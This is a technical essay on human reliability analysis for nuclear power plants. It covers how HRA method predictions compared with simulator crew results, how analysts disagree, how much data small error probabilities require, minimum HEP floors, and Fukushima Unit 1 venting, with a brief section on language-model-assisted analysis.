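Many of the predictions for the hardest events were also too low. Nearly all analysts gave the complex loss of feedwater an HEP above 0.1, which is high for a PRA, yet seven crews in ten failed. Many of these predictions were below the range that fitted the crew results. The same was true of the two hardest tube-rupture events at Halden and the two hardest events in the US study. For the loss of pump cooling, ASEP was the only one of the four US methods that did not underestimate the HEP.

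According to the NRC, some analysts underestimated the hard events because they did not consider diagnosis. Others described the crew's problems correctly but did not adjust the HEP to account for them. Methods that ask for a detailed story of how a crew might fail, such as ATHEANA, often led analysts to foresee what crews did. But these analysts' HEPs were not consistently closer to the results, because the methods gave them no reliable way to turn the story into a number.

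An analysis can also produce an HEP of the right size but misidentify why operators fail. In the US study, one ASEP team's HEPs followed the difficulty ranking reasonably well, but most of its HEP for bleed and feed came from execution, whereas the crews struggled to recognise that the flow reading was false. A plant that followed this analysis might redesign its switches when it should be training operators to question the reading.

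No method was consistently conservative, in the sense of giving HEPs that were too high. At Halden, the same method could give one of the highest HEPs for one event and one of the lowest for another. Regulators often treat simple methods as safe for screening because they assume these methods overestimate HEPs. If a screening HEP is too low, the analyst may drop an important action before anyone studies it in detail. According to the NRC, these results do not support using ASEP or SPAR-H for screening.

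Forester and colleagues found that the US predictions were better overall than the Halden predictions and varied less, although the teams' estimates for the same event still typically differed by a factor of ten or more. The plant visits may have helped, but so may the fact that many of the analysts had taken part in the first study or knew its results. The US study could not separate these explanations.

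### An ASEP analysis without diagnosis

One of the two ASEP teams at Halden, from the National Autonomous University of Mexico, undermined its analysis of the tube rupture with a single assumption. It assumed that crews had nothing left to diagnose once they entered their emergency procedures, which guide them by the plant's symptoms. Its HEPs therefore covered only execution errors.

For the leaking valve with the false indicator, the team predicted an HEP of 0.025, one of the values in ASEP's execution table. All seven crews failed. If the HEP had been 0.025 and the crews had failed independently, the probability of this result would have been about six in a trillion.

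Adding diagnosis from ASEP's time curve would have helped only partly. At five minutes the nominal curve gives 0.2, for a total of about 0.225, which would still have made seven failures in seven attempts extremely unlikely. ASEP's rule on misleading instruments would have given the correct HEP of 1.0, but because of its assumption, the team never reached the step where that rule applies.

The same team estimated HEPs for lowering the reactor pressure of 0.004 in the base version and 0.025 in the complex one. Of the 14 crews, one failed in the base version and two failed in the complex one. Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, consider these HEPs too low as well. The evidence is much weaker here, because if each HEP were correct, at least that many crews would still fail about 5% of the time.

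The other Halden team that used ASEP, led by NRC staff, left out diagnosis in both accidents. It predicted a failure probability of 0.02 for isolating the steam generator in the complex tube rupture, where half the crews failed. It also treated the base and complex versions as the same when estimating failure to start bleed and feed after the steam generators had run dry, although crews in the complex version had to recognize that two level readings were false.

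In the loss of feedwater, where the Mexican team did include diagnosis, its prediction was probably too high instead of too low. It predicted an HEP of 0.312 for the late start of bleed and feed in the complex version, but none of the seven crews failed. Liao and colleagues attribute this mainly to a pessimistic estimate of the time left for diagnosis, and the steep curve magnified the effect of that estimate. If the HEP were 0.312, all seven crews would succeed about 7% of the time, so their results are much weaker evidence against this prediction than against the 0.025.

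Both ASEP teams in the US study included diagnosis, which Liao and colleagues think improved the teams' analyses. Liao and colleagues add that a team can still overlook mental work, because ASEP directs attention to the main steps of a procedure. Crews keep interpreting the plant's condition during the smaller steps, and some crews make mistakes there.

### Crews that missed one deadline and met the next

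The seven crews that failed to start bleed and feed before the steam generators ran dry had a second deadline 25 minutes later. Most analysts used THERP's dependence formulas and tended to give the second deadline a higher HEP than the first. All seven crews met the second deadline, starting bleed and feed 4, 6, 7, 9, 15, 17 and 24 minutes after the steam generators were empty.

The situation had changed in the crews' favour. Once the steam generators were dry, the level readings were flat but at different heights, which made it easier to see that some of the instruments had failed. In the runs where crews had got some flow from the weak pump, the pump then stopped, so they no longer had a competing task. The earlier failure did not prevent the crews from correcting their mistake, because they now had new evidence against it.

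*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* suggests that this may be negative dependence, in which failing at one action makes failure at the next less likely. As is normal practice, none of the teams had allowed for this. The term needs care here because both deadlines apply to the same action. Any crew that misses the second deadline has already missed the first, so the share of crews missing the second can't be lower among those that missed the first than among all crews. The late crews' failure rate can only be meaningfully compared with the HEP that an analyst would give the late start if it were a separate task.

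Suppose that separate HEP is 0.05. THERP's formulas then give the following results:

| Dependence | HEP for the second deadline | Probability that all seven crews meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.05 | 70% |
| Low | 0.10 | 49% |
| Moderate | 0.19 | 24% |
| High | 0.53 | 0.5% |

The seven successes are strong evidence against high dependence, but they are consistent with zero, low or even moderate dependence, and they cannot prove that the dependence was negative. One of the seven was also nearly a failure, since the slowest crew had one minute left. The 25-minute limit is an average estimate of when core damage would begin, which the Halden simulator could not model accurately.

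The choice of dependence level has a large effect on a PRA, because core damage in this accident requires the crew to miss both deadlines. Seven of the ten crews missed the first deadline, but none missed both. Given that rate of missing the first, high dependence implies that about 37% of crews would miss both, while zero dependence implies 3.5%. The NRC recommends that analysts look at how the plant and the available information change between two actions. The usual questions, such as whether the same crew uses the same procedure in the same place, would have suggested high dependence here.

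## Differences between analysts

Two analysts using the same method for the second bleed-and-feed deadline can reach HEPs of 0.05 and 0.53 if one assumes zero dependence and the other assumes high dependence. Estimates can also differ because analysts use different methods, or because the same analyst gives a different answer on another day.

### What an error factor covers

An error factor is designed to express how uncertain a method's own numbers are, assuming the analyst has chosen the right inputs, so it covers none of these differences between analysts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the uncertainty it expresses "parameter uncertainty" in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*. EMBRACE is a Korean method that takes its error rates and response times from simulator records. It fixes the spread of crews' times at a σ of 0.34 and sets the error factor by the size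 of the human error probability, from 10 for values below 0.001 down to 2 for values between 0.03 and 0.5.

In the bleed-and-feed example, the crew needs 8 minutes and has 13, so EMBRACE's time formula gives a 0.077 probability of running out of time. Leaving cognitive errors aside, an error factor of 2 puts the 90% range at 0.038 to 0.15. This range assumes the times are known, so if a second analyst thinks the crew needs 10 minutes, the formula gives 0.22, which is outside the range.

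Variation within a single analyst is the least studied kind. Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*, describe it as considerable but give no figure, and no published study seems to have measured how closely analysts reproduce their own human error probabilities. This is awkward to test because an analyst who remembers the first analysis will probably repeat it. Any measured difference between two analysts also includes each one's day-to-day variation.

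### Three rounds at Ispra

In the 1980s the European research centre at Ispra, in Italy, ran the Human Factors Reliability Benchmark Exercise, in which different teams analysed the same human actions. According to Boring and colleagues, the teams needed three rounds to reach a similar enough level of detail for their results to be compared. The event definitions had not specified how much detail to include. For example, "failure to start safety injection" could mean failing to turn a switch, or it could include every alarm and procedure step leading up to that action.

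The way analysts combine the HEPs of individual tasks can greatly change the HEP for the whole event. Boring and colleagues simulated a loss of outside power in which one failure event contained about 25 tasks, each with an HEP of about 0.0028. They suggest using the mean or median of the task values for the event, which gives 0.0028. If instead any single error were enough to cause the failure, and the errors were independent, the HEP would be 0.067. Two teams that agreed on every task could therefore differ by a factor of 24 on the event. The true value is probably somewhere in between, because some errors have no consequences and crews correct others.

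In the later simulator studies, the organisers defined the failure events themselves, so the results do not include disagreement between analysts over how to define them. Analyses of real plants may therefore differ more than the results of these studies do.

### The spread in the two simulator studies

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* gives the spread of HEPs in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The Halden and US figures are hard to compare because the Halden figures leave out the highest and lowest HEP for each event, while the US ones apparently include them. The range also tends to grow with the number of teams. The last column of the table adjusts for both differences. It is the error factor of a lognormal distribution that would typically produce the reported spread in 14 random draws for Halden and nine for the US study, the assumed number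 of analyses in each.

| Event | Reported spread, orders of magnitude | Highest HEP ÷ lowest | Equivalent error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, tube ruptures, without extremes | 1.5 to 2 | 30 to 100 | 11 to 23 |
| Halden, loss of feedwater, without extremes | about 1 | 10 | 5 |
| US, most events | 1 to 1.5 | 10 to 30 | 4 to 7 |
| US, plain tube rupture | about 3 | 1,000 | 46 |

On this rough conversion, the Halden teams disagreed most about tube ruptures. Their disagreement about the loss of feedwater was similar to that in most of the US events. Nearly every Halden team used a different method, so the Halden figures include differences between analysts as well as between methods, although they are usually read as differences between methods alone.

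Estimates differed by about three orders of magnitude for the plain tube rupture, the event that all nine US teams considered the easiest. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) takes this as a sign that analysts have no agreed baseline HEP for generally good conditions. This matters because the plain tube rupture is closer to the events in a normal PRA than the study's harder events are.

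The analysts agreed most closely on bleed and feed in the 13-minute window, where eight of the nine human error probabilities were well within a factor of ten of each other and two were identical. No crew faced that window, so nobody knows how accurate these estimates were.

### Teams that used the same method

In the US study, teams using the same method produced HEPs within about a factor of ten of each other for most events. HEPs were somewhat more consistent with ASEP, ATHEANA and EPRI's combination of CBDT and HCR/ORE than with SPAR-H. For EPRI's methods, this holds only if one excludes a low HEP from a team that misunderstood the definition of the event.

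*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* warns that two or three teams per method cannot provide conclusive evidence of consistency. A simple calculation supports the warning. If HEPs from a method scatter with an error factor of 10, two teams' estimates would be within a factor of two of each other 27% of the time and more than a factor of ten apart 24% of the time. With four methods, one could easily look erratic by chance. Each team analysed several events, which helps a little, but a team that misreads a method on one event will probably misread it on others.

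SPAR-H's poor result is still plausible. Its time levels change the HEP by factors of ten or more, and according to Liao and colleagues it gives little guidance on the analysis that comes before the ratings. One of the two SPAR-H teams also submitted HEPs that did not differ between events as its written analysis implied, and the team apparently did not check whether they made sense.

Teams can also disagree even when their HEPs are similar. Forester and colleagues compared the reasoning behind similar HEPs and found several cases in which teams gave different reasons for the failure, or attributed different shares of it to diagnosis and execution.

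### How choices about time separate the results

Many of the differences start with the timeline. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* traces them to decisions that the methods leave open, such as which procedure steps to count, how to estimate the time an action takes, and how much time to add for distractions and delays. Analysts often got their time estimates from interviews with trainers, but some relied directly on the answers and others used them only to supplement their own analysis. Some asked whether operators would take an action, while others talked through the procedure step by step with plant staff, which seemed to give a better understanding. Trainers also seemed to disagree more as the scenarios became more complex.

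Analysts may, for example, choose different cues. In the US loss of feedwater, an analyst could start the clock at the first alarms, or later, when the water level in two steam generators had fallen below 50% and the procedure called for bleed and feed. The table uses ASEP to show how such choices affect the HEP in the bleed-and-feed example. The changes of two and three minutes are assumed, and each HEP is the sum of the medians for diagnosis and execution.

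| Analyst's choice | 13-minute window | 45-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| As in the earlier calculation | 0.10 | 0.0043 |
| Cue comes three minutes later | 0.15 | 0.0044 |
| Execution takes five minutes instead of three | 0.13 | 0.0044 |
| No credit for a second person who catches errors | 0.12 | 0.020 |
| All three changes | 0.22 | 0.021 |

In the short window, the result depends mainly on how the analyst allocates the minutes. That allocation hardly matters in the long window, where the credit for recovery changes the HEP nearly fivefold. On the HCR/ORE curve with a σ of 0.57, the two timing changes together would raise the short-window diagnosis HEP from 0.11 to 0.5, so the effect of a disagreement about minutes also depends on the method.

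The disagreement over recovery appeared in the US study's analyses of the plain tube rupture, which crews had two to three hours to deal with. Of the three teams that used EPRI's methods, one gave crews credit for recovering from a wrong diagnosis. The other two did not, which made their HEPs higher. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* calls their choice unnecessarily conservative given the time available. However, Liao and colleagues accept that an analyst may leave recovery out on purpose, provided the analyst explains the decision and can return to the event if it turns out to be important.

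### Five teams with one method

IDHEAS AT-POWER, which the NRC and EPRI developed for accidents at full power, was meant to reduce differences between analysts. *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method* (Liao, Morrow and colleagues, 2016) reports preliminary results from a trial with four teams of two or three analysts. Two teams came from industry and two from the NRC, and the project's own staff made up a fifth.

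The conditions favoured agreement, because the four teams took a two-day course in the method, received the same documents and could interview the same operator. They analysed five events that the organisers had defined. In this method, analysts choose the relevant ways a crew could fail and follow a decision tree for each one. Every path ends in an HEP that experts estimated in advance. The teams did not see these values, and they wrote down the HEPs they expected before learning their results.

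| Event | Time window | Spread of expected HEPs | Spread of HEPs from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tube rupture | about 3 hours | under 10-fold | about 100-fold |
| Bleed and feed with a false flow reading | 45 minutes | over 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Restore cooling to the pump seals | about 19 minutes | over 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps | about 19 minutes | – | about 10-fold |
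| Lower the reactor pressure after a small leak | at least 2 hours | over 10-fold | about 1,000-fold |

Using the method made the teams disagree more about the plain tube rupture. One team included a way of failing that the others considered unlikely, and the teams also differed over recovery and the ratings of several factors.

Liao and colleagues note that the human error probabilities for the two events adapted from the US study fell in a narrower range than they had there. But this trial had five teams instead of nine, and fewer teams tend to give a narrower range. A tenfold spread among five teams corresponds to an error factor of about 5, which is no better than for most events in the US study, where the teams used several methods. Liao and colleagues conclude that they have no strong evidence that analysts are consistent with one another.

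For bleed and feed, all five teams agreed on the most important way the crew could fail, but they chose three neighbouring paths through the same decision tree. As a result, two teams' HEPs were about ten times lower than those of the other three. One of those three had misinterpreted some of the factors, so part of the agreement among them was accidental.

The trial left out the method's analysis of uncertainty in the times, a serious omission because the two events with windows of hours produced the largest spreads. The US teams likewise disagreed most about the event with the longest window and least about the one with 13 minutes. One reason may be that a short window pushes every HEP towards 1, leaving less room to differ. With hours available, the HEP depends on how much credit the analyst gives for recovery and how low an HEP they will accept. The pattern comes from only a few events,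 and the teams also disagreed about what made the small leak difficult, so time may not fully explain the spreads.

The method was also slow to use. Most teams averaged about 38 hours per event and expected to need 16 to 24 hours even with practice.

### Definitions and expert panels

Precise event definitions make HEPs comparable but don't guarantee that analysts will agree. The Halden teams disagreed widely about tube ruptures despite carefully written event definitions, and one US team misread a definition.

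Expert elicitation could also reduce differences between analysts. Experts set the values in IDHEAS AT-POWER's decision trees, so analysts do not choose those numbers, although they can still disagree about which path to take. Every team in the trial used the same values, so the trial could not show whether another panel of experts would have produced similar ones. In ATHEANA, experts judge the probability of each event afresh. Its two US teams were fairly consistent, but two teams are too few to show that the procedure was the reason.

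### Software and language models

EMBRACE's support software automates some of the choices that analysts make differently. It finds a route through the emergency procedures, matches sentences in the procedures to 22 types of basic task, and calculates a reference cue time when there are several cues. The analyst still marks the main steps of the route, estimates the times, and rates factors such as stress, which can multiply an error probability by 5.

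Kim and colleagues write that the software reduces variability between analysts and within the same analyst, but they tested only the interface. Five specialists in design and human factors, with help from an AI tool, looked for features that could confuse users. They found unclear feedback, weak protection against accidental actions and no checks on the values that users enter. Nobody compared the HEPs of analysts who used the software with those of analysts who did not, so the claim is reasonable but untested.

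Language models could automate the qualitative work as well. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two tube-rupture scenarios and then analyse them with IDHEAS-ECA. Two experts in the method, Xing and Chang, reviewed the analysis. The scenarios were technically coherent, but the model had skipped the timeline and the task analysis. It credited the crew with cues from before the reactor shutdown, whereas PRA analysts normally credit only those in the emergency procedures. It also split actions that belong in one event into several, and used terms from other HRA methods.

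Several of these mistakes resemble the ones that separated human teams. Hildebrandt and Arigi gave the model no plant documents or procedures, so it had only its training to rely on. Newer models may do better. The test also didn't measure consistency, because it covered a single analysis that stopped before calculating any HEPs. A language model could easily repeat an analysis fifty times and, unlike a human analyst, start each time with no memory of its earlier answers. That would at least measure how much its results vary from one run to the next, and nobody seems to have measured the equivalent variation in people.

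Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, proposes tighter control of the language model. The model would work through the method one step at a time, using only approved sources. It could not begin rating the factors until a reviewer had accepted the boundaries of the event or marked them for review. If a procedure excerpt was missing, the model should output a request for it, and test cases would deliberately include such gaps. This addresses the vague definitions that caused trouble at Ispra, but so far Hildebrandt offers only a worked example and has not tested whether the approach makes analyses more consistent.

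Other researchers are automating different parts of the work. Hildebrandt cites a 2025 system by Xiao and colleagues that uses several language models and a structured database to estimate base HEPs. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate a whole control room team, including members who keep quiet because of a superior's authority. Analysts would need to compare such simulated teams with real crews before using the simulated failure rates.

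### Whether agreement is evidence of accuracy

Agreement between analysts is good evidence when they could easily have made different mistakes. If they all use the same tool, they share its mistakes, and comparing their results cannot reveal them. Suppose a tool's numbers have an error factor of 10, while the differences between its users have an error factor of only 3. The average of nine analysts' HEPs would still have an error factor of slightly over 10, because averaging reduces only the differences between analysts, but the HEPs would look fairly precise because they were close together.

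EMBRACE fixes σ, which removes disagreement between analysts over its value, whether or not that value is right for the plant in question. With 8 minutes required and 13 available, everyone who uses the fixed value gets a 0.077 probability of running out of time. A σ of 0.28 would give 0.04, and one of 0.57 would give 0.20.

Teams in the simulator studies sometimes made the same error, as when many gave low HEPs to the hardest events. Most US teams also gave similar execution HEPs for bleed and feed and for the plain tube rupture. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* suggests that this may be partly because they took the values from the same source, such as THERP. If teams agree because they all used THERP, their agreement adds almost no evidence for its values.

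A shared tool still prevents arithmetic mistakes, makes comparisons between plants fairer, and lets a regulator correct a bad number once for everybody. But someone has to compare a number with what crews do to find out that it is bad. Boring and colleagues make a similar point about automated methods, which developers might be tempted to adjust until they match human analysts. Since analysts vary so much, they may be a poor benchmark, and data on actual performance would be a better one.

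## How much data a small error probability needs

Checking an HEP of 0.001 against what crews do requires observing thousands of attempts at the action. Those attempts can support an upper bound, a value that the true HEP probably does not exceed. At 95% confidence, if the true HEP were above the bound, a result as good as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time. A best estimate is the analyst's most representative value, and the true HEP may easily be higher. A cautious guess is a value that the analyst deliberately sets high. It has no stated confidence, and the screening values of ASEP and SPAR-H show that it can still be too low.

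### No failures in n trials

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

95% upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the four US crews that all started bleed and feed in time, the 95% upper limit on the error probability is 53%. Fourteen runs at Halden without a failure would give a limit of 19%.

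| Upper limit wanted | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The test is also hard to pass. If the true HEP were 0.001, crews would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. Even at a true HEP of 0.0001, they would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

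### What a prior adds

Bayesian updating lets an analyst combine trials with what was known before. The simplest version treats the prior knowledge as imaginary trials:

mean HEP = (prior failures + observed failures) / (prior trials + observed trials)

The table shows the 95th percentile of the HEP after clean runs, for three possible priors.

| Prior | After 14 clean trials | After 3,000 clean trials |
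|---|---|---|
| One failure in two trials | 0.18 | 0.0010 |
| Half a failure in one trial | 0.13 | 0.0006 |
| Half a failure in 500 trials | 0.004 | 0.0005 |

With 14 trials, the choice of prior changes the limit nearly fiftyfold. The last prior starts with a mean of 0.001, and fourteen successes lower it only to 0.00097, so an analyst who reports that figure is reporting the prior. With 3,000 trials, the priors differ by a factor of two. (The middle one is a common default, and it reproduces the NRC's range of 0.0002 to 0.17 for ten clean runs.)

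A prior with almost no weight can produce an HEP far lower than the data support when no failures have been observed. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis that gave every combination of conditions a prior HEP of 0.001 with the weight of a thousandth of a trial. This works when the data contain failures, but for a task with 14 successes and no failures, the same formula would give a mean HEP of 0.00000007.

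Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, tried Bayesian updating on invented data structured like the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA. As in the real collection, the harsher conditions had the fewest entries. Where a condition had none, the result matched the prior. The 95th percentile of an HEP was typically 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th, and perhaps 5 to 10 times where data were sparse. These ratios may understate the uncertainty, because the prior allowed a condition to multiply the HEP by no more than 5, while the NRC's actual entries on time pressure include increases of up to sevenfold. Even with no data, that prior gives a ratio of only 4 between the multiplier's 95th and 5th percentiles.

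### SACADA and HuREX

Accidents are too rare to supply the trials needed, so Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant wants to collect data, largely automatically, from its crews' regular simulator training (Petkov, 2026, *Symptom Identification, Modeling, and Context Observation Data Mining System*). The United States and South Korea already have large databases of this kind.

*The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* (Chang, Bley and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that the NRC developed with the operator of the South Texas nuclear plant. Plant staff use SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application) to plan and debrief training, and the NRC receives the results. The unit of data is a training objective, such as identifying the ruptured steam generator, which staff rate as satisfactory or not. An objective can cover one instruction or several steps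 of a procedure, so the number of opportunities for error depends partly on who wrote the scenario. Staff also record conditions such as workload and the time available. The version that Kim, Chang and colleagues used had about 18,000 data points, but there are between 60,000 and 3 million possible combinations of conditions, depending on the type of mental work.

An analyst therefore has to pool results from situations that are similar but not identical, and the estimate depends on which ones are included. Two analyses of bleed and feed split it into the same three objectives, one of which was deciding what to do. For that objective, the analysis that accepted only identical conditions got an HEP of 0.053. The other also accepted similar conditions, found 4 failures in 1,169 cases, and got 0.0034. Requiring identical conditions leaves few cases, but accepting similar ones may bring in easier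 situations.

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute started collecting data for HuREX (Human Reliability data EXtraction) in 2017. Its experts use videos and simulator logs to count every small task that the procedures require, which takes more work but depends less on individual judgement. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) tabulates 189 errors in 31,962 opportunities. Most come from 165 training runs in a digital control room, but the figures for directing the work come from older analog control rooms. The table shows some of the digital results. The means and percentiles use the prior of half a failure in one trial.

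| Task | Errors | Opportunities | Mean HEP | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare readings | 1 | 6,930 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| Check an indicator | 19 | 9,572 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Operate a simple control | 37 | 2,762 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Adjust a control continually as the plant responds | 29 | 556 | 0.053 | 0.069 |
| Identify the plant's overall state | 1 | 197 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Diagnose the event | 0 | 12 | 0.038 | 0.145 |

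There are plenty of data on errors in comparing two readings but almost none on errors in diagnosis, where crews in the simulator studies failed most seriously. Without a prior, twelve diagnoses with no errors give a 95% upper confidence limit of 22% on the error probability.

The large counts also overstate the evidence somewhat. Each digital run contributed about 160 opportunities, all from one crew on one day, and a crew that misunderstands the state of the plant may make several related errors. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of trials per run and ρ is the correlation between them. With m at 160 and a correlation of only 0.01, 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 1,160 independent ones, and the zero-failure limit rises from 0.001 to about 0.0026.

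### From small tasks to a whole action

EMBRACE turns the Korean data into an HEP for a whole action. The analyst finds the procedure steps critical to success, splits them into HuREX's small tasks, adds up their error probabilities with adjustments for the conditions, and multiplies by the probability that nobody corrects the error. In Kim, Chang and colleagues' worked example for bleed and feed, the task error probabilities add up to 0.078. A later procedure step for checking the result halves the HEP to 0.039. The three analyses with SACADA data gave 0.019, 0.039 and 0.061 for a different type of plant.

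The agreement within a factor of about three is encouraging, but none of these values is an upper bound. The halving in the Korean example comes from THERP's dependence rules, because HuREX had data only on operators who catch their own or a colleague's error in the course of the work. Adding up small tasks also assumes that the list of tasks covers the ways a crew can fail. The Korean records include ten runs of the complete bleed-and-feed scenario. Even if all ten crews had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure probability for the whole action would be 26%.

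The published values have also changed. HuREX has 7 errors in 366 contacts with people outside the control room, a rate of 0.019. The 2022 example used 0.012 for such a contact, and the EMBRACE table that Kim and colleagues published in 2026 gives 0.0018. The newer values describe ideal conditions, which may explain part of the drop. The table also gives the same value, 0.00216, for three tasks (diagnosing, identifying the plant's state and predicting its behaviour), presumably because EMBRACE's developers pooled them. Setting an upper limit of 0.00216 for diagnosis alone would take about 1,400 trials without an error. An earlier statistical analysis of HuREX found no condition that significantly affected these three tasks, but with only one error in 213 opportunities, it was very unlikely to find any.

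### Students and simplified simulators

Students are easier to recruit than licensed crews, and they make more errors, so each hour of testing yields more information. This is the idea behind the Idaho National Laboratory experiments that Yang and Park used for their dependence estimates. Participants worked alone on one of two simulators. Rancor is a very simplified plant, and the Compact Nuclear Simulator is closer to a real one. The difficulty is converting the results into HEPs for a full control room, as the results for continual adjustment of a control show:

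| Setting | Errors | Opportunities | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor, students | 22 | 44 | 50% |
| Rancor, licensed operators | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Compact simulator, students | 5 | 118 | 4% |
| Compact simulator, licensed operators | 1 | 128 | 0.8% |
| Full simulator, licensed crews (HuREX) | 29 | 556 | 5% |

For licensed operators, the choice of simulator changes the error rate more than fortyfold, and the full simulator's rate lies between the other two. A single conversion factor from "simple" to "full" would therefore not work for this task. Park and colleagues propose models for estimating full-simulator HEPs from simplified-simulator HEPs, and present the student data as a complement to data from licensed crews. The experiments seem more useful for studying what makes errors more likely than for bounding how often a trained crew makes them.

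### Whether training stands for real events

The zero-failure limit applies only to the conditions that the trials sampled. Even in a full simulator, crews expect trouble and know that nobody will be hurt. If the error rate were twice as high in a real event, 3,000 training trials without an error would support a limit of 0.002 for that event instead of 0.001, and more training trials would not reveal the difference.

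The bias may also go the other way and make errors look too likely, because trainers like difficult scenarios. All three bleed-and-feed scenarios in SACADA combined several equipment failures, including a leaking steam generator tube, and a plain loss of feedwater might be easier to handle. Comparing training with records of real events would help, but SACADA may not yet contain such records, since the NRC has listed actual events among the "new" kinds of data for it. For conditions that training does not normally cover, such as a control room fire, Kim, Chang and colleagues recommend expert judgement and the research literature.

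### Minimum HEPs

No database comes close to the trials that an HEP of 0.00001 would need, yet methods can produce such values, especially when an analyst multiplies the HEPs of several actions. Many analysts therefore use a minimum HEP, a floor that replaces any lower result. It stands for causes of failure that nobody has thought of or that the method leaves out. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), an interim guide, proposes these floors:

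| Case | Floor | EPRI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| One simple action, short of time or with possible distractions | 0.0001 | Somewhat below typical equipment failure |
| One familiar action, with ample time and low workload | 0.00001 | Between the other two values |
| The same, with far more time than needed and many indications | 0.000001 | Failure is almost inconceivable |
| Several actions with low dependence | 0.00001 | Matches the floor for one complex function in very good conditions |
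| Several actions with very low dependence | 0.000001 | Joint failure is very unlikely |

EPRI sets no floor on the joint human error probability (HEP) of truly independent actions. To count as independent, the actions must serve different safety functions at different times, with a successful action in between, which suggests that the crew again understands the plant's condition correctly. The NRC's guide to good practices suggests that the joint HEP in one accident sequence should not fall below about 0.00001 without a justification, because analysts can rarely rule out random events that affect several actions, such as a heart attack. Two independent actions with HEPs of 0.001 have a joint HEP of 0.000001, so the NRC's floor would raise it tenfold. MERMOS, a French method, instead adds a residual probability of 0.00001 to 0.0001 to the probability of the failures that analysts can identify.

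Practice varied even more in EPRI's informal survey of US utilities. Four of the seven respondents reported no floor for single actions, and the other three used floors from 0.000001 to 0.001. Few analyses needed a floor, because the usual methods rarely give such low HEPs for a single action.

The argument for a floor is that every method omits something, and an HEP near zero would hide a vital action. This supports having a floor but doesn't show where to set it. EPRI acknowledges that none of the existing approaches is "grounded on objective evidence". It based its own floor of 0.0001 on equipment reliability, because a higher floor might swamp the equipment failures in the risk model. This convention is a sensible way to keep the model usable, but it provides no information about how often people fail.

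A floor that is too high also does harm. EPRI reports that the floor of 0.00001 has moved some events that would have counted as very low risk into a more serious category of the NRC's oversight process. The floor also gives engineers nothing to fix, because the causes of error it covers are unknown by definition.

A floor also does not prevent an HEP from being far too low. For the 42-minute diagnosis, it would raise the lognormal curve's estimate from 0.00000005 to perhaps 0.00001, which is still a thousand times too small if one crew in a hundred keeps a wrong diagnosis.

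EPRI's alternative is to find the HEP that would change a decision, and then argue about whether it is credible. Suppose an accident starts once in 100 years, two human failures together would turn it into core damage, and the plant can accept core damage once in a million years. The joint HEP then has to stay below 0.0001. Showing that directly would take about 30,000 trials of the complete sequence in which the two failures never occurred together, so in practice the argument has to rest on the alarms, the procedures and the chances to recover.

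## Emergency actions beyond the design basis since Fukushima

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of accidents its designers planned for. For these accidents, an analyst can usually assume that the control room has power, the instruments work and a written procedure fits the situation. A flood or earthquake beyond the design basis can make all three assumptions false at once. Pumps stop, rooms go dark, and instrument readings disappear as the batteries run down. Water or debris may block the way to a valve. Procedures give only general guidance because nobody can write detailed steps for damage they cannot foresee.

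In an ordinary emergency, the control room crew follows its procedures and directs the field operators. Beyond the design basis, a technical support centre elsewhere on the site may make the main decisions, and it may be unclear who gives orders to the people outside. All this changes the timeline, because the cue may never arrive, the diagnosis may depend on a radio report, and execution may begin with clearing a road.

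### Venting Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 left Unit 1 of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant without AC power or most of its instruments. Pressure rose in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Shortly after midnight, the site superintendent ordered preparations for venting, or releasing gas through a pipe to keep the containment from failing. Operators could not open the vent valves from the control room without power and compressed air, so someone had to go to the valves in the dark.

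The first team set out at about 9 a.m., after the plant heard that nearby residents had left, and opened one valve partway by hand. High radiation forced a second team to turn back before it reached the other valve, so workers looked for a portable compressor to drive that valve with air. The pressure fell at about 2:30 p.m., some fourteen and a half hours after the order, and about nine of those hours passed before anyone left for the valves.

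Xing, Kichline and colleagues note in *Applying HRA to FLEX* (2020) that nobody had anticipated needing a compressor, and that finding one significantly delayed the venting. Aftershocks kept interrupting the work, and tsunami warnings made the superintendent worry about losing his seawater pumps. A timed walk-through before the accident would have missed nearly all of these delays.

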